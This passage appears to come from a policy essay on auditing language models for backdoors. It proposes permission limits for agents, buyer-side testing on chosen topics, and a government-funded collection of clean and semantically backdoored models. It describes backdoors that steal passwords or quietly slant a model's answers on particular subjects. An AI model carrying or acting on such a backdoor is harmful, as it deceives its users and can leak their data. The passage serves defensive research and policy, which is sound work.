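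Another recommendation is to limit what an AI agent can do without approval, such as running commands or sending data. This would limit the damage from a backdoor that steals passwords, but it does little against one that slants the model's answers, because the model needs no special permission to answer a reader.

Buyers have one advantage over a general auditor, because they know what they will use the model for. A newspaper can test the model on the parties and candidates it covers, and a bank can test it on its own and its competitors' products. At RAVEN's 180 answers per topic, testing 50 topics requires 9,000 answers, which is manageable, and a person who knows the subject can judge the unusual answers.

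Governments have paid for some of the relevant research, but the American TrojAI programme has ended. A continuing audit programme could start with services that fine-tune models for customers, where the mystery shopping method is most realistic.

A government could also fund the test collection that researchers lack. The collection would need thousands of clean models with documented histories, made with many training recipes, and a smaller number of models with semantic backdoors on topics known only to the organisers. Some of the backdoors should be introduced during pre-training, and some of the models should be as large as those in commercial use. Training the large models would account for most of the cost, so a developer might have to contribute them.
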